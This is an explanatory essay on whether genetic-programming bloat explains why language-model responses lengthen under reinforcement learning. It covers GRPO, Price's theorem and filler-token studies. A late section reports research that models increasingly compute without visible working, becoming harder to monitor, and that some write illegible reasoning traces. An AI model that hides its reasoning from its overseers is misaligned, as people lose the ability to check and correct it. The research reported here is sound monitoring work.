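# Limits of the analogy between code bloat and language-model verbosity

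## Code bloat, verbose models and the comparison between them

Genetic programming is a search method that keeps a population of computer programs, selects the better ones and varies them to make the next generation. The programs tend to grow over the generations without getting better at their task, which researchers in the field call bloat. Something that looks similar happens in the later stages of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, receives a score for each and shifts toward whatever scored well. Over many rounds, the responses often get longer. If this is also bloat, more than thirty years of research on evolved programs could help explain it and perhaps prevent it.

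The comparison with genetic programming concerns the length of a model's responses and how that length changes during training. Bloat in the genetic programming sense is unrelated to software engineers' complaint about applications that have piled up features and take too much memory. It also differs from a newer complaint about AI coding tools, which concerns the finished code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on code written by language models, reports that this code is often longer than it needs to be. In one comparison, code from AI agents was 2.3 times more verbose than code in 473 open-source Python projects. Kadam knew of no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code.

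### Genetic programming and bloat

Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree, with operations at the branching points and inputs and constants at the leaves. For example, x + 1 is a plus sign with two leaves below it. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) includes a run small enough to follow by hand. The task is to find a program that matches the curve x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1, using x, random constants and the four arithmetic operations.

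The run starts with four random programs, which compute x + 1, x² + 1, the constant 2, and x. The system runs each program on 21 values of x, from −1.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and adds up the errors. These test inputs are called the fitness cases, and the total error is the program's fitness. Lower fitness is better in this example. The program for x + 1 has the best fitness at 7.7, followed by x² + 1 at 11.0, the constant at 17.98, and x at 28.7.

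Selection comes next. Fitter programs have a better chance of becoming parents, though weak ones keep some chance. The most common method is the tournament, in which the system draws a few programs at random and makes the best of them a parent. It then produces new programs in two main ways:

- Mutation replaces a random part of one parent with new random code. In the example it hits the program for the constant 2 and swaps the 2 for x divided by x, which always gives 1 (the system returns 1 even when x is 0). The error falls from 17.98 to 11.0.
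- Subtree crossover copies one parent, cuts out a random subtree and puts in its place a copy of a random subtree from another parent. In the example it takes 1 + x·x, removes one of the two x leaves and inserts x + 1. The child is 1 + (x + 1)·x, which equals x² + x + 1 exactly, and the run stops.

Real runs evolve populations of at least several hundred programs, usually for ten to fifty generations, and crossover traditionally produces about 90% of the children.

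Program size already changes in this toy run. The winning child has seven nodes, while the parent it copied had five, and the extra nodes made it correct. The program for x + 1, however, is written as (x + 1) − 0. The subtraction of zero is inactive code, or an intron, which one can remove without changing what the program computes.

In the early 1990s, researchers began to notice that the average size of programs in a population often stayed flat for some generations and then rose quickly, typically with no matching rise in fitness. In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) list "redundancy", "introns" and "fluff" among the names for this growth. Poli and colleagues define bloat as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". They warn against equating growth with bloat, because most runs begin with small random programs that may have to grow before they can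 handle all the fitness cases. Identifying bloat therefore requires comparing program size with fitness. Bloat wastes computing time, makes programs hard to interpret and may make them generalise badly to new inputs.

In 2008 the field still had no single accepted explanation for bloat. Among the classic theories, the replication accuracy theory holds that programs succeed when their offspring behave as they do, and that bloated programs have such offspring more often. The removal bias theory holds that crossover can remove small inactive subtrees without harm and, on average, replaces them with larger ones. The search-space theory holds that long programs outnumber short ones at any given level of fitness. The crossover bias theory holds that crossover makes many tiny programs, which selection discards, leaving the larger ones to breed. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming*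 (2024) also describes hitchhiking, an effect observed in the related field of genetic algorithms, in which useless code spreads because it happens to sit next to useful code.

### How a language model writes and how training changes it

Given a prompt and the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model, viewed as this probability distribution over the next token, a policy. Generation stops when the policy produces a special end token or the response uses up its token budget (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*).

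The policy determines the distribution of response lengths only through the probability of the end token at each position. If that probability were a constant 1%, responses would average 100 tokens, and at 0.5% they would average 200. In practice the probability is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and much higher after a finished answer, but the example illustrates how sensitive length is to this probability.

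The model already writes fluent text when reinforcement learning begins, because it has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of writing (pretraining). Lambert (2025) lists this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as one of the main differences from ordinary reinforcement learning, where a policy traditionally starts random. How training then changes the model depends on where the scores come from.

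Nobody can write a formula for qualities such as tone or helpfulness, so developers collect pairs of responses, ask people or another AI which is better, and train a reward model to predict those judgements. The reward model gives each whole response a single score while the policy trains. For InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT inherited, OpenAI used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and a further 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, developers commonly add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's distribution moves away from that of a fixed reference model.

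Mathematics and programming allow a simpler kind of reward, a verifiable reward, which comes from a rule or a test, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) call training on such rewards the standard approach for reasoning tasks, but they point out that it is coarse because a nearly complete solution with one small slip gets the same zero as a hopeless one.

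DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drew attention to response length. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training that rewarded correct final answers and a required format but put no constraint on the reasoning itself. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Average response length also rose steadily, until the model was generating hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. Other groups have since reproduced the lengthening with various algorithms.

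DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. One step begins with a prompt, to which the policy writes a group of different responses; Han and colleagues, for instance, sampled twelve, each with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The verifier or reward model scores them all. The algorithm then computes the advantage of each response, which says how much better it scored than the average response to the same prompt:

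advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If three of the twelve responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Every token in a response, including the end token, receives that response's advantage. The update then makes tokens from the better responses more probable where they occurred, and tokens from the worse responses less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value (20% is a usual margin). If all twelve responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

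### The argument from bloat to verbosity

Length appears nowhere in DeepSeek's reward for correct answers, just as it appears nowhere in the error total of the evolved programs, and yet in both cases it goes up. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argued from a mathematical analysis that the tendency toward long responses arises from the optimisation itself, and they questioned the common assumption that longer responses improve accuracy. Growth that comes out of the search and brings no return is very nearly the definition of bloat. Written out, the analogy runs like this:

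1. Genetic programming and the reinforcement learning of language models both search over objects of variable length, trees in one case and responses in the other.
2. The score depends on what the object achieves and takes no account of its length.
3. Length grows anyway, beyond what the score repays.
4. So the same causes are at work in both.
5. So the remedies that help against bloat should help against verbosity.

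The inference to common causes is the weak point in the logic, since two things can grow for different reasons. The best support for it comes from Langdon, Soule and colleagues, who argued in *The Evolution of Size and Shape* (1999) that bloat is due mainly to the distribution of fitness among possible programs. They concluded that, without bias, bloat is in general inherent in any search technique that uses a variable-length representation. This would include language models if they met the condition about bias, but a pretrained model hardly does.

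Some evidence from genetic programming points the other way. In *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, Ratle and Sebag replaced the usual breeding with a grammar that defines a probability distribution over programs, and drew new programs from it. Program size stayed constant on the one problem they studied. They suggested that the growth of introns might be a side effect of crossover, and asked for more experiments. Still, their system resembles a language model more than ordinary genetic programming does, because a language model is also a probability distribution that training samples from and adjusts.

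The analogy also treats both systems as searches over variable-length objects, which leaves out what happens to the objects afterwards. An evolved program passes its code on to its descendants, whereas a language model's response is a sample that isn't used again after the update. The policy persists, and its number of parameters stays the same however long the responses get.

A plain correctness check ignores length, but reward models often do not. Many favour longer responses, which explains the growth without a theory of bloat. Even when the reward does not depend on length, the loss function can treat long and short responses differently. Liu and colleagues traced part of the lengthening under GRPO to this difference in treatment.

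Length also doesn't always grow. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO reduced the average response length almost to zero, as the model began giving terse answers with hardly any reasoning. Han and colleagues derived a condition that would explain changes in either direction. GRPO pushes toward longer responses only when the correct responses in a group are longer on average than the incorrect ones. A KL penalty, when developers use one, keeps the policy near its starting point, and standard genetic programming has no equivalent. When length does grow, the growth may be useful. DeepSeek-R1-Zero became about five times as accurate while its responses lengthened, so the warning in the Field Guide fully applies to it.

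Theories that explain code bloat by crossover don't apply to language models, which change by gradient updates, small adjustments to their parameters. A model's length habits also come largely from pretraining. The hitchhiking explanation may carry over better, since GRPO gives a filler phrase the same advantage as the step that solved the problem.

The conclusion about remedies could be true even if all the earlier claims are false. The usual treatment for bloat is parsimony pressure, which lowers a program's fitness by an amount that rises with its size. Developers can similarly subtract a length penalty from a model's reward. In the audio experiments, length stayed stable under the full method, which included such a penalty, but grew out of control when the penalty was removed. However, a length penalty should shorten responses whatever made them long, so its success is little evidence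 about whether the two kinds of growth have a common cause.

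## What grows: an inherited program or a sampled output

In genetic programming, the system runs the growing program on the fitness cases and copies it into the next generation. In a language model, only the output text grows. Training carries forward the model's weights, and their number is fixed.

*On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* distinguishes the genotype, the structure that crossover and mutation change, from the phenotype, the structure that determines behaviour. Bloat is growth of the genotype. In a language model, training changes a set of weights that cannot grow. A response is behaviour, and the reward is based on it. By this definition a language model cannot bloat, however long its responses become. The two kinds of growth might still share a cause, but calling long responses bloat gives the word a new meaning.

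Running time is a closer counterpart to response length than program size is. A short program with a loop can run for a million steps, and a language model similarly runs the same weights once for every token it writes. A 4,000-token response takes about ten times as many runs as a 400-token one. In genetic programming, the difference between size and running time is often easy to miss, because a tree without loops evaluates each node about once per fitness case, so a tree twice as large takes about twice as long.

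The text also contributes to the model's computation. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats reasoning tokens, which a model writes before its final answer, as carriers of state. Each run of the model starts afresh, and the text so far carries the unfinished computation from one run to the next. This text resembles an execution trace, the record of intermediate values that a programmer prints to see what a program did, except that the model reads its trace back in at every step.

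One could defend the analogy by treating the text as the program and the weights as the machine that executes it. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod et al., 2025) comes close to this view when it speculates that reasoning tokens may work as additions to the prompt that make a right answer more likely, whether or not a person can understand them. Even so, nothing copies this text into a next generation, so a wordy habit can persist only through the weights.

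### Deleting inactive code and deleting tokens

Suppose an evolved program contains the term 0 × (x + 3). The term is zero for every x, so replacing it with 0 does not change what the rest of the program computes.

Banzhaf and Bakurov, who wrote the phenotype paper, automated this kind of deletion. Their method records the output of every subtree on the training data and replaces subtrees that have identical outputs with the smallest of them. In tests on five regression problems, with 30 runs of 100 generations, the average program shrank to between a half and a third of its size. In one of the best programs from late in a run, the method removed a whole branch because the program multiplied it by zero. The outputs stayed the same, apart from rounding errors in about 1% of cases.

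Even here the test is limited, because two subtrees that agree on the training data may disagree on some other input. The stripped programs also grew over the generations, though much more slowly than the full ones, so inactive code accounts for much, but not all, of the growth.

No sentence in a reasoning trace is guaranteed by construction to be removable in this way. A transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) produces each token by drawing on every earlier position in the text, through a mechanism called attention, so deleting a sentence changes the input to every later step. The change may make no practical difference, but one has to run the model to find out.

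Sometimes most of the words in a model's reasoning are dispensable. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that removing every token except numbers and symbols, which left the sequence of intermediate results, had little effect on accuracy. The tasks, such as multiplying two five-digit numbers, are unusually well suited to this because the numbers hold nearly everything the next step needs. A legal or medical argument is harder to reduce to its numbers.

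### Filler tokens as computation

A transformer computes internal vectors at each position in the text, layer by layer. Later positions can use these vectors as well as the word itself. A row of dots between a question and its answer therefore gives the model extra positions for computation, although the dots contain no information.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) demonstrated the effect in a small transformer with 34 million parameters. The task, 3SUM, presents a list of short digit strings and asks whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For lists of twelve, the model was 100% accurate when dots came before the answer and 66% accurate, little better than guessing, when it had to answer immediately.

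Teaching the model to use the dots was hard. Half of the training examples contained worked solutions, and these had to break the problem into sums that don't depend on one another. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71% on slightly longer lists, no better than with no dots. Worked solutions in which each step depended on the last didn't help the model use dots either, because all the dots pass through the same fixed number of layers. They add room for parallel work but don't allow a longer chain of steps. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler.

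The filler dots were useful, but not all of them were necessary. When Pfau and colleagues retrained only the last attention layer to answer from fewer dots, about 60% of the original number was enough for 98% accuracy. They expected this because they had supplied about twice as many dots as there were pairs of numbers to add.

Large models have since begun to benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On sums of two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements, DeepSeek V3 gained only three points. Very long filler brought no further gain and eventually lowered accuracy.

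To test whether the dots held part of the calculation, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of similar equation problems and moved the internal vectors at the dots from one problem to the other, leaving the visible text unchanged. This changed the model's answer in about 35% of cases, and in about 6% the model gave the other problem's answer. They could also read the value of an intermediate variable from these vectors in about 82% of the problems the model solved. These tasks have well-defined intermediate values, so the results may not extend to vaguer reasoning.

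Other results are more mixed. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models by making them answer immediately after the numbers from 1 to 100. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication, while GLM-5 did not improve significantly on either. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models, but inserting more than 64 copies of a padding token severely reduced most models' performance.

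In one of Baherwani and colleagues' tests, filler still helped when they blocked the filler positions from using the question, so the model can't have been using those positions to work on the problem. The filler may have helped by shifting positions or redistributing attention. A gain from filler therefore doesn't prove hidden reasoning.

An attempt to strengthen the effect through reinforcement learning, with group-based advantages like those of GRPO, gave Qwen3-235B strong preferences for certain kinds of filler but no lasting benefit from using it. Filler computation can therefore explain why deleting apparently empty tokens may do harm, but it is a much weaker explanation of why responses lengthen during training.

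### Truncating and swapping reasoning traces

Some reasoning models write text that looks even less useful than polite phrases. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* studies 14 models, ten of them trained to reason, on difficult science questions. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often drifted into random words, nonsense phrases and scraps of other languages, then returned to clear prose in their final answers. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek trained both R1 and R1-Zero, almost never did this, which suggests that reinforcement learning is the cause.

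The study then tested whether the strange text affected accuracy. It graded the legibility of QwQ's traces chunk by chunk, cut each trace where it became illegible, and made the model answer from the legible part alone. Accuracy fell by 53%, presumably in relative terms.

The removed text clearly mattered, but the gibberish in it may not have, because the cut took away everything after the first illegible chunk, including any clear reasoning. Illegible text also tends to come late in a trace, when the model is closest to its answer. Cutting clear traces at the same point would show how much of the loss comes from stopping early. When QwQ answered each question 100 times, its legible and illegible attempts succeeded about equally often (the average correlation was 0.06). Even if the model makes some use of gibberish, it doesn't seem to be a more powerful way of reasoning than plain language.

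Valmeekam and colleagues avoided the problem of interpreting English by training transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each a 30 × 30 grid with a correct path. One model was trained on only the mazes and paths. A second was also trained on records of each cell that A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, considered while searching the maze. For a third, the researchers shuffled these records so that each maze came with a record from a different maze. The second and third models had to write a search record before giving a path.

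The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes of each type that the models solved. The models had trained only on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which contain no loops. Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops either, but the cave-like ones do.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Cave-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
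| Swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

The swapped traces were unrelated to the maze being solved, and none of the traces the model wrote was valid. Yet removing traces from the training data lowered the score on the Wilson mazes by more than 70 points, so even meaningless traces had a large effect. The benefit may have arisen during training, because the traces gave the models far more text to learn from, or it may have come from computation while answering. This comparison alone can't separate the two.

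Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that consistency matters more than correctness. In a smaller dataset, swapping a few of the traces reduced accuracy, but swapping nearly all of them restored it. Further training with GRPO raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 79.9% to 89.6% with correct traces and from 83.3% to 99.5% with swapped ones. Another model, trained on correct traces of mazes with loops, improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on that type of maze under GRPO, while the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Rewarding the answer can evidently improve accuracy without making the reasoning any more sensible to a reader.

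The maze models also wasted tokens. On familiar mazes, traces were longer when the problem was harder for A* (a rank correlation of 0.98), but on an unfamiliar type this relation vanished. Given 100 empty grids, which are trivially easy, a model solved only five and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Of all these results, this looks most like bloat, because the model wrote a great deal with almost no benefit. But unfamiliar input seems to have triggered it, whereas bloat builds up over the course of a search.

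### Hard problems with little visible working

Models can sometimes do more useful computation without writing more text. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. One of its tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.

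OpenAI researchers found a similar trend across models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. They linked it partly to greater capability and partly to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing costs. The magazine also mentions earlier OpenAI work in which a fairly small model with long reasoning sometimes matched a more powerful one with short reasoning. Such length isn't waste, even though it takes more compute, because running for longer can make up for weaker weights, much as a simple program can reach a result by running for longer.

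Even the comparison with running time may not hold for every model. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that its models can compute for longer before each reasoning token. Such a model can do more computation while writing fewer tokens. If its responses get shorter, it may still be doing the same amount of computation without writing it out, so a token count alone doesn't show whether computation has fallen.

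### What deletion can show, and where padding is easier to find

If deleting certain tokens doesn't reduce accuracy across many questions, the model can do without them on questions of that kind. But those tokens may have duplicated work elsewhere in the trace. When a trace works out the same sum twice, one can often delete either version without reducing accuracy, but not both.

A fall in accuracy after deleting text is harder to interpret. The deleted words may have held information, the model may have used their positions for computation, or the edited text may be so unlike what the model normally writes that it disrupts the rest of the output. Baherwani and colleagues saw this kind of disruption when they inserted lists of animals or fruits before the answers of Qwen3.5-397B. The model's multiplication accuracy dropped from about 90% to almost zero as it abandoned the short answer format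 and wrote at length. Deleting text could have the same effect.

Better controls can separate some of these explanations. Replacing the deleted words with an equal number of dots removes the information but keeps the positions. Transplants like those of Brauer and colleagues change the internal computation without changing the text. Even if a deletion does harm, the original length may not have been necessary, since the same model with different training might reach the answer in half the tokens. These tests also don't explain why the tokens appeared. Tests for inactive code have the same limit, which is why genetic programming has several theories of bloat as well as a method for finding it.

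Final answers are a simpler case. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) distinguishes intermediate tokens from the solution and from commentary that the user can read. A closing summary or an offer of further help can't have contributed to a solution the model has already given. Deleting it leaves the earlier text unchanged, much as removing a branch multiplied by zero leaves a program's output unchanged, and a person can judge whether the reader has lost anything. If the conversation continues, though, the deletion can affect later responses, because the earlier answer becomes part of the model's input.

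A chatbot without a separate reasoning stage may open its answer by working towards the result, and a preamble that only repeats the question could serve as filler. Measures of verbosity should therefore count reasoning and final answer separately, because a single total doesn't distinguish extra working from pleasantries.

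## The covariance between length and score

The covariance between length and score strongly affects whether evolved programs or model responses get longer on average. It is positive when longer items tend to score better and negative when they tend to score worse. In genetic programming, it gives the expected change in program size exactly. In language models, the link between this covariance and changes in length depends on more assumptions, some of which don't hold in real training.

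### The size evolution equation

Subtree crossover changes the size of most of the programs it produces, so it seems the obvious place to look for the cause of growth. On average, though, its effects on size cancel out. A child's size is

child = first parent − removed subtree + inserted subtree

Crossover is symmetric if the chance of choosing particular crossover points does not depend on which parent the system drew first. Every exchange is then as likely as the same exchange with the parents' roles reversed. In the toy run, crossover replaced a single leaf with x + 1, which has three nodes, so the child gained two nodes. With the parents' roles reversed, the same cuts would have replaced x + 1 with the leaf, and the child would have lost two nodes. Over all such pairs, the removed and inserted subtrees have the same average size, so the expected size of a child equals the expected size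 of a selected parent.

Poli and colleagues give this result as the size evolution equation:

expected mean size in the next generation = Σ size × selection probability

The sum runs over all program sizes, and the selection probability is the chance that a parent has that size. Subtracting the current mean gives the expected change:

expected change in mean size = Σ size × (selection probability − current share)

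If each program size is selected in proportion to its share of the population, the expected change in mean size is zero. The mean can rise only if selection favours some larger programs over some smaller ones.

Poli and colleagues point out that the equation does not explain bloat. Any explanation still has to agree with it. In the removal bias theory, for example, crossovers that hit small inactive subtrees tend to enlarge the child, but the remaining crossovers must shrink their children enough that crossover adds no code on average. The population grows because the enlarged children keep their parent's fitness, while many of the others lose important code and don't become parents. The crossover bias theory already agrees with the equation because it attributes growth to selection against tiny programs.

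### Price's theorem and selection without fitness

The size evolution equation is a special case of a theorem that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives it in a few lines. Suppose each type in a population has a share q and a trait value z, such as its size. After one round of selection and reproduction these become q′ and z′. The change in the mean trait splits into two parts:

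Σ q′z′ − Σ qz = Σ (q′ − q)z + Σ q′(z′ − z)

The first part comes from changes in the shares and the second from changes in the trait itself. Now let w be a type's relative fitness, the factor by which its share grows, so that q′ = wq. The average of w is 1, because the shares always add up to 1. The first part is then Σ q(w − 1)z, which is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait:

change in mean trait = Cov(w, z) + average of w × (z′ − z)

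When the trait is program size, the second term is the average size difference between a child and its selected parent. Symmetric crossover makes this zero in expectation, leaving only the covariance. Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, made this connection explicit and used it to calculate the parsimony pressure needed to control program size. Langdon and Poli, in *Price's Theorem and the MAX Problem*, had earlier reported experimental evidence that the theorem applies to genetic programming populations. In their runs, the covariance between fitness and the frequency of program elements in the first few generations could predict how evolution would proceed.

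If selection ignores fitness, relative fitness can't covary with size except by chance, and bloat should stop. According to *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming*, Walter Tackett found in 1994 that programs did not bloat when selection ignored fitness, and that otherwise their average growth was proportional to the selection pressure. So crossover alone isn't enough to cause bloat.

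Very long runs can reach a similar state without anyone switching fitness off. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) describes populations in which every program had the same fitness for tens or hundreds of generations. Program size then rose and fell in an apparently random walk. But even a little remaining selection can matter. In a population of 500 programs studied in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (2019), an average of only 0.38 children per generation had lower fitness than the rest, yet this was enough to double the average tree size over nearly three thousand generations.

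### Length mass in GRPO

Han and colleagues derive a similar quantity for GRPO, which they call length mass. Wherever a response could have ended but continued, making the chosen token more probable makes ending less probable, so they add up the advantages of all ordinary tokens in a group. They then subtract the advantages of the end tokens, because making an end token more probable has the opposite effect.

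A response of length L has L − 1 ordinary tokens and one end token, all with the same advantage A. It contributes

A(L − 1) − A = AL − 2A

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the 2A terms cancel:

length mass = Σ A × L

For a reward of 1 or 0, this sum simplifies further. Let N be the number of responses, m the share that are correct and σ the standard deviation of the scores, which is √(m(1 − m)). Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − m)/σ and each incorrect one −m/σ. Adding up the Nm correct and N(1 − m) incorrect responses gives

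length mass = N × σ × (mean length of correct responses − mean length of incorrect responses)

The covariance between score and length is m(1 − m) times the same difference in means. Length mass is therefore N times the covariance, divided by σ, so the two always have the same sign.

Han and colleagues conclude that GRPO is a "faithful amplifier" of whatever link between correctness and length the model's samples already have. They add that a model can't exploit length in this setting, because lengthening raises the objective only if longer responses are correct more often. That claim is too strong if it means that the extra words must be useful. Longer responses may be correct more often because they contain an extra check, but they may also contain padding, and the covariance is the same whichever part helped.

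Their training plots show response length rising under GRPO, but not the difference in length between correct and incorrect responses, so they don't test the formula directly. The derivation also assumes that every response ends with an end token. A response that reaches the token limit has none, and it usually scores zero because it never gives an answer. These responses are by definition the longest in their group, so their low scores push the covariance down.

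GRPO has a rough counterpart to Tackett's result. The length mass is zero when all responses to a prompt score the same, whereas evolved programs can still drift in size when their scores are equal. A verifier that scores at random is a closer match, because it produces score differences unrelated to quality. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed verifiers using J, the rate at which a verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. A perfect verifier has J = 1 and a random one has J = 0. In their theory, the model improves when J is positive, stalls when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks reproduced the boundary at zero.

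J was defined in a study of accuracy, but the definition also has a consequence for length. If the verifier's mistakes don't depend on length, the covariance between score and length is J times the covariance between correctness and length. The first covariance is therefore half the second when J = 0.5, and zero on average when the verifier is random.

### Eight programs and eight responses

Suppose eight items have the following lengths, and each correct item scores 1 and each incorrect one 0:

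- correct: 500, 500, 700, 700
- incorrect: 300, 300, 500, 500

The correct items have an average length of 600, the incorrect ones 400, and all eight 500. The average of length times score is 2,400/8 = 300. Subtracting the product of the average length and the average score, 500 × 0.5 = 250, gives a covariance of 50.

First treat the items as programs and the lengths as numbers of nodes. Under fitness-proportional selection, a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. Only the four correct programs can be parents, each with a probability of 25%. The size evolution equation then gives an expected increase of 100 nodes:

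| Size | Current share | Selection probability | Size × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.25 | 0 | −75 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 700 | 0.25 | 0.50 | +175 |

The expected mean size rises from 500 to 600. Price's theorem gives the same increase. Relative fitness is the score divided by the average score of 0.5, so its covariance with size is 50/0.5 = 100.

Suppose the items are eight responses to one prompt and the lengths are numbers of tokens. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for correct responses and −1 for incorrect ones. The length mass is 2,400 − 1,600 = 800, which agrees with 8 × 0.5 × 200. It is a weighted count of tokens, not a prediction that the next responses will be 800 tokens longer. Its effect on length depends on the learning rate and on how the model responds to the update. If the correct and incorrect lengths were swapped, the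 length mass would be −800 and fitness-proportional selection would lower the mean program size by 100.

The two systems also respond differently to task difficulty. The next table keeps the 200-unit gap between correct and incorrect lengths but varies how many of the eight items are correct.

| Correct items | Covariance | Change in mean program size | Length mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 21.9 | +175 | 529 |
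| 4 of 8 | 50 | +100 | 800 |
| 7 of 8 | 21.9 | +25 | 529 |

Fitness-proportional selection has the largest effect when success is rare, because a few successful programs then supply all the parents. The length mass is largest when half of the responses are correct. So the two effects can differ a lot in size even when the covariance is the same.

### From selection to policy gradients

Selection changes how often each program supplies offspring. GRPO changes the parameters that determine the probability of each response, so another step is needed before one can treat its update as a form of selection. Replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary game theory, provides most of that step. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare it with policy gradient methods, the family to which GRPO belongs. Under replicator dynamics,

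rate of change of an option's probability = probability × (its score − average score)

When the options are complete responses, the rate of change of average length is the sum of each response's length times the rate of change of its probability. This sum equals the covariance between length and score, as in the first term of Price's theorem. The second term is absent because each response keeps its length and only its probability changes.

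*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes replicator dynamics as the limit of certain learning rules as their step size approaches zero, and cites a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin for one such rule. Ordinary policy gradient is close to this limit but differs in one respect. A policy usually stores a number called a logit for each option and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Hennes and colleagues show that a policy gradient step changes each logit by the option's advantage multiplied by its probability, whereas in replicator dynamics the change is the advantage alone. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) finds the same mismatch and notes that it disappears under natural gradient ascent, which measures a step by how far it moves the distribution rather than the parameters.

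The extra factor arises because a response with a probability of 1% appears in only about one sample in a hundred, so training rarely has a chance to reinforce it. Dividing the response's update by its probability could compensate for this. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) show in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this correction cancels out in softmax policy gradient but remains in the replicator version, which makes the replicator updates noisier.

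For the eight responses above, the extra factor changes only the speed if all eight are equally probable. With unequal probabilities, it can even reverse the direction. Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses, each with its own logit:

| Response | Length | Score | Probability | Replicator change | Policy gradient change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.120 | +0.043 |
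| B | 1,000 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.040 | −0.002 |
| C | 300 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.160 | −0.042 |

The last two columns give the initial rates of change in probability, using the score minus the average score as the advantage. Correct responses average 400 tokens and the incorrect one has 300, so the covariance is positive, at 16. Under replicator dynamics, the average length rises at a rate of 16. Under policy gradient, it falls at a rate of about 5.4, because the common short answer gains so much probability that the rare long one loses some, even though both are correct.

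Rad and colleagues found a similar competition when they modelled GRPO as a flow of probability between recurring types of response. If the verifier is better than chance, the incorrect types disappear, and the correct type that was most probable at the start eventually takes over. In the three-response example, this would be the 200-token answer. The covariance at the start of training is therefore a poor predictor of final length, even in a simplified model.

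Hennes and colleagues also show that the extra factor makes policy gradient slow to adapt. They used a repeated game in which the opponent switches strategy after 40% of the rounds. By then the learner rarely chose the action that had become the right one, so its probability recovered slowly. Similarly, a model that had almost stopped writing long responses could be slow to start again even if they began to score better.

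The comparison also leaves out clipping. *Co-RL* (2026) notes that clipping is inactive in GRPO in the limit of very small updates. With larger updates, some tokens reach the clipping limit and stop contributing to the gradient, although the length mass still counts them in full. Each token's weight in the loss also matters, and *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how dividing by response length changes it.

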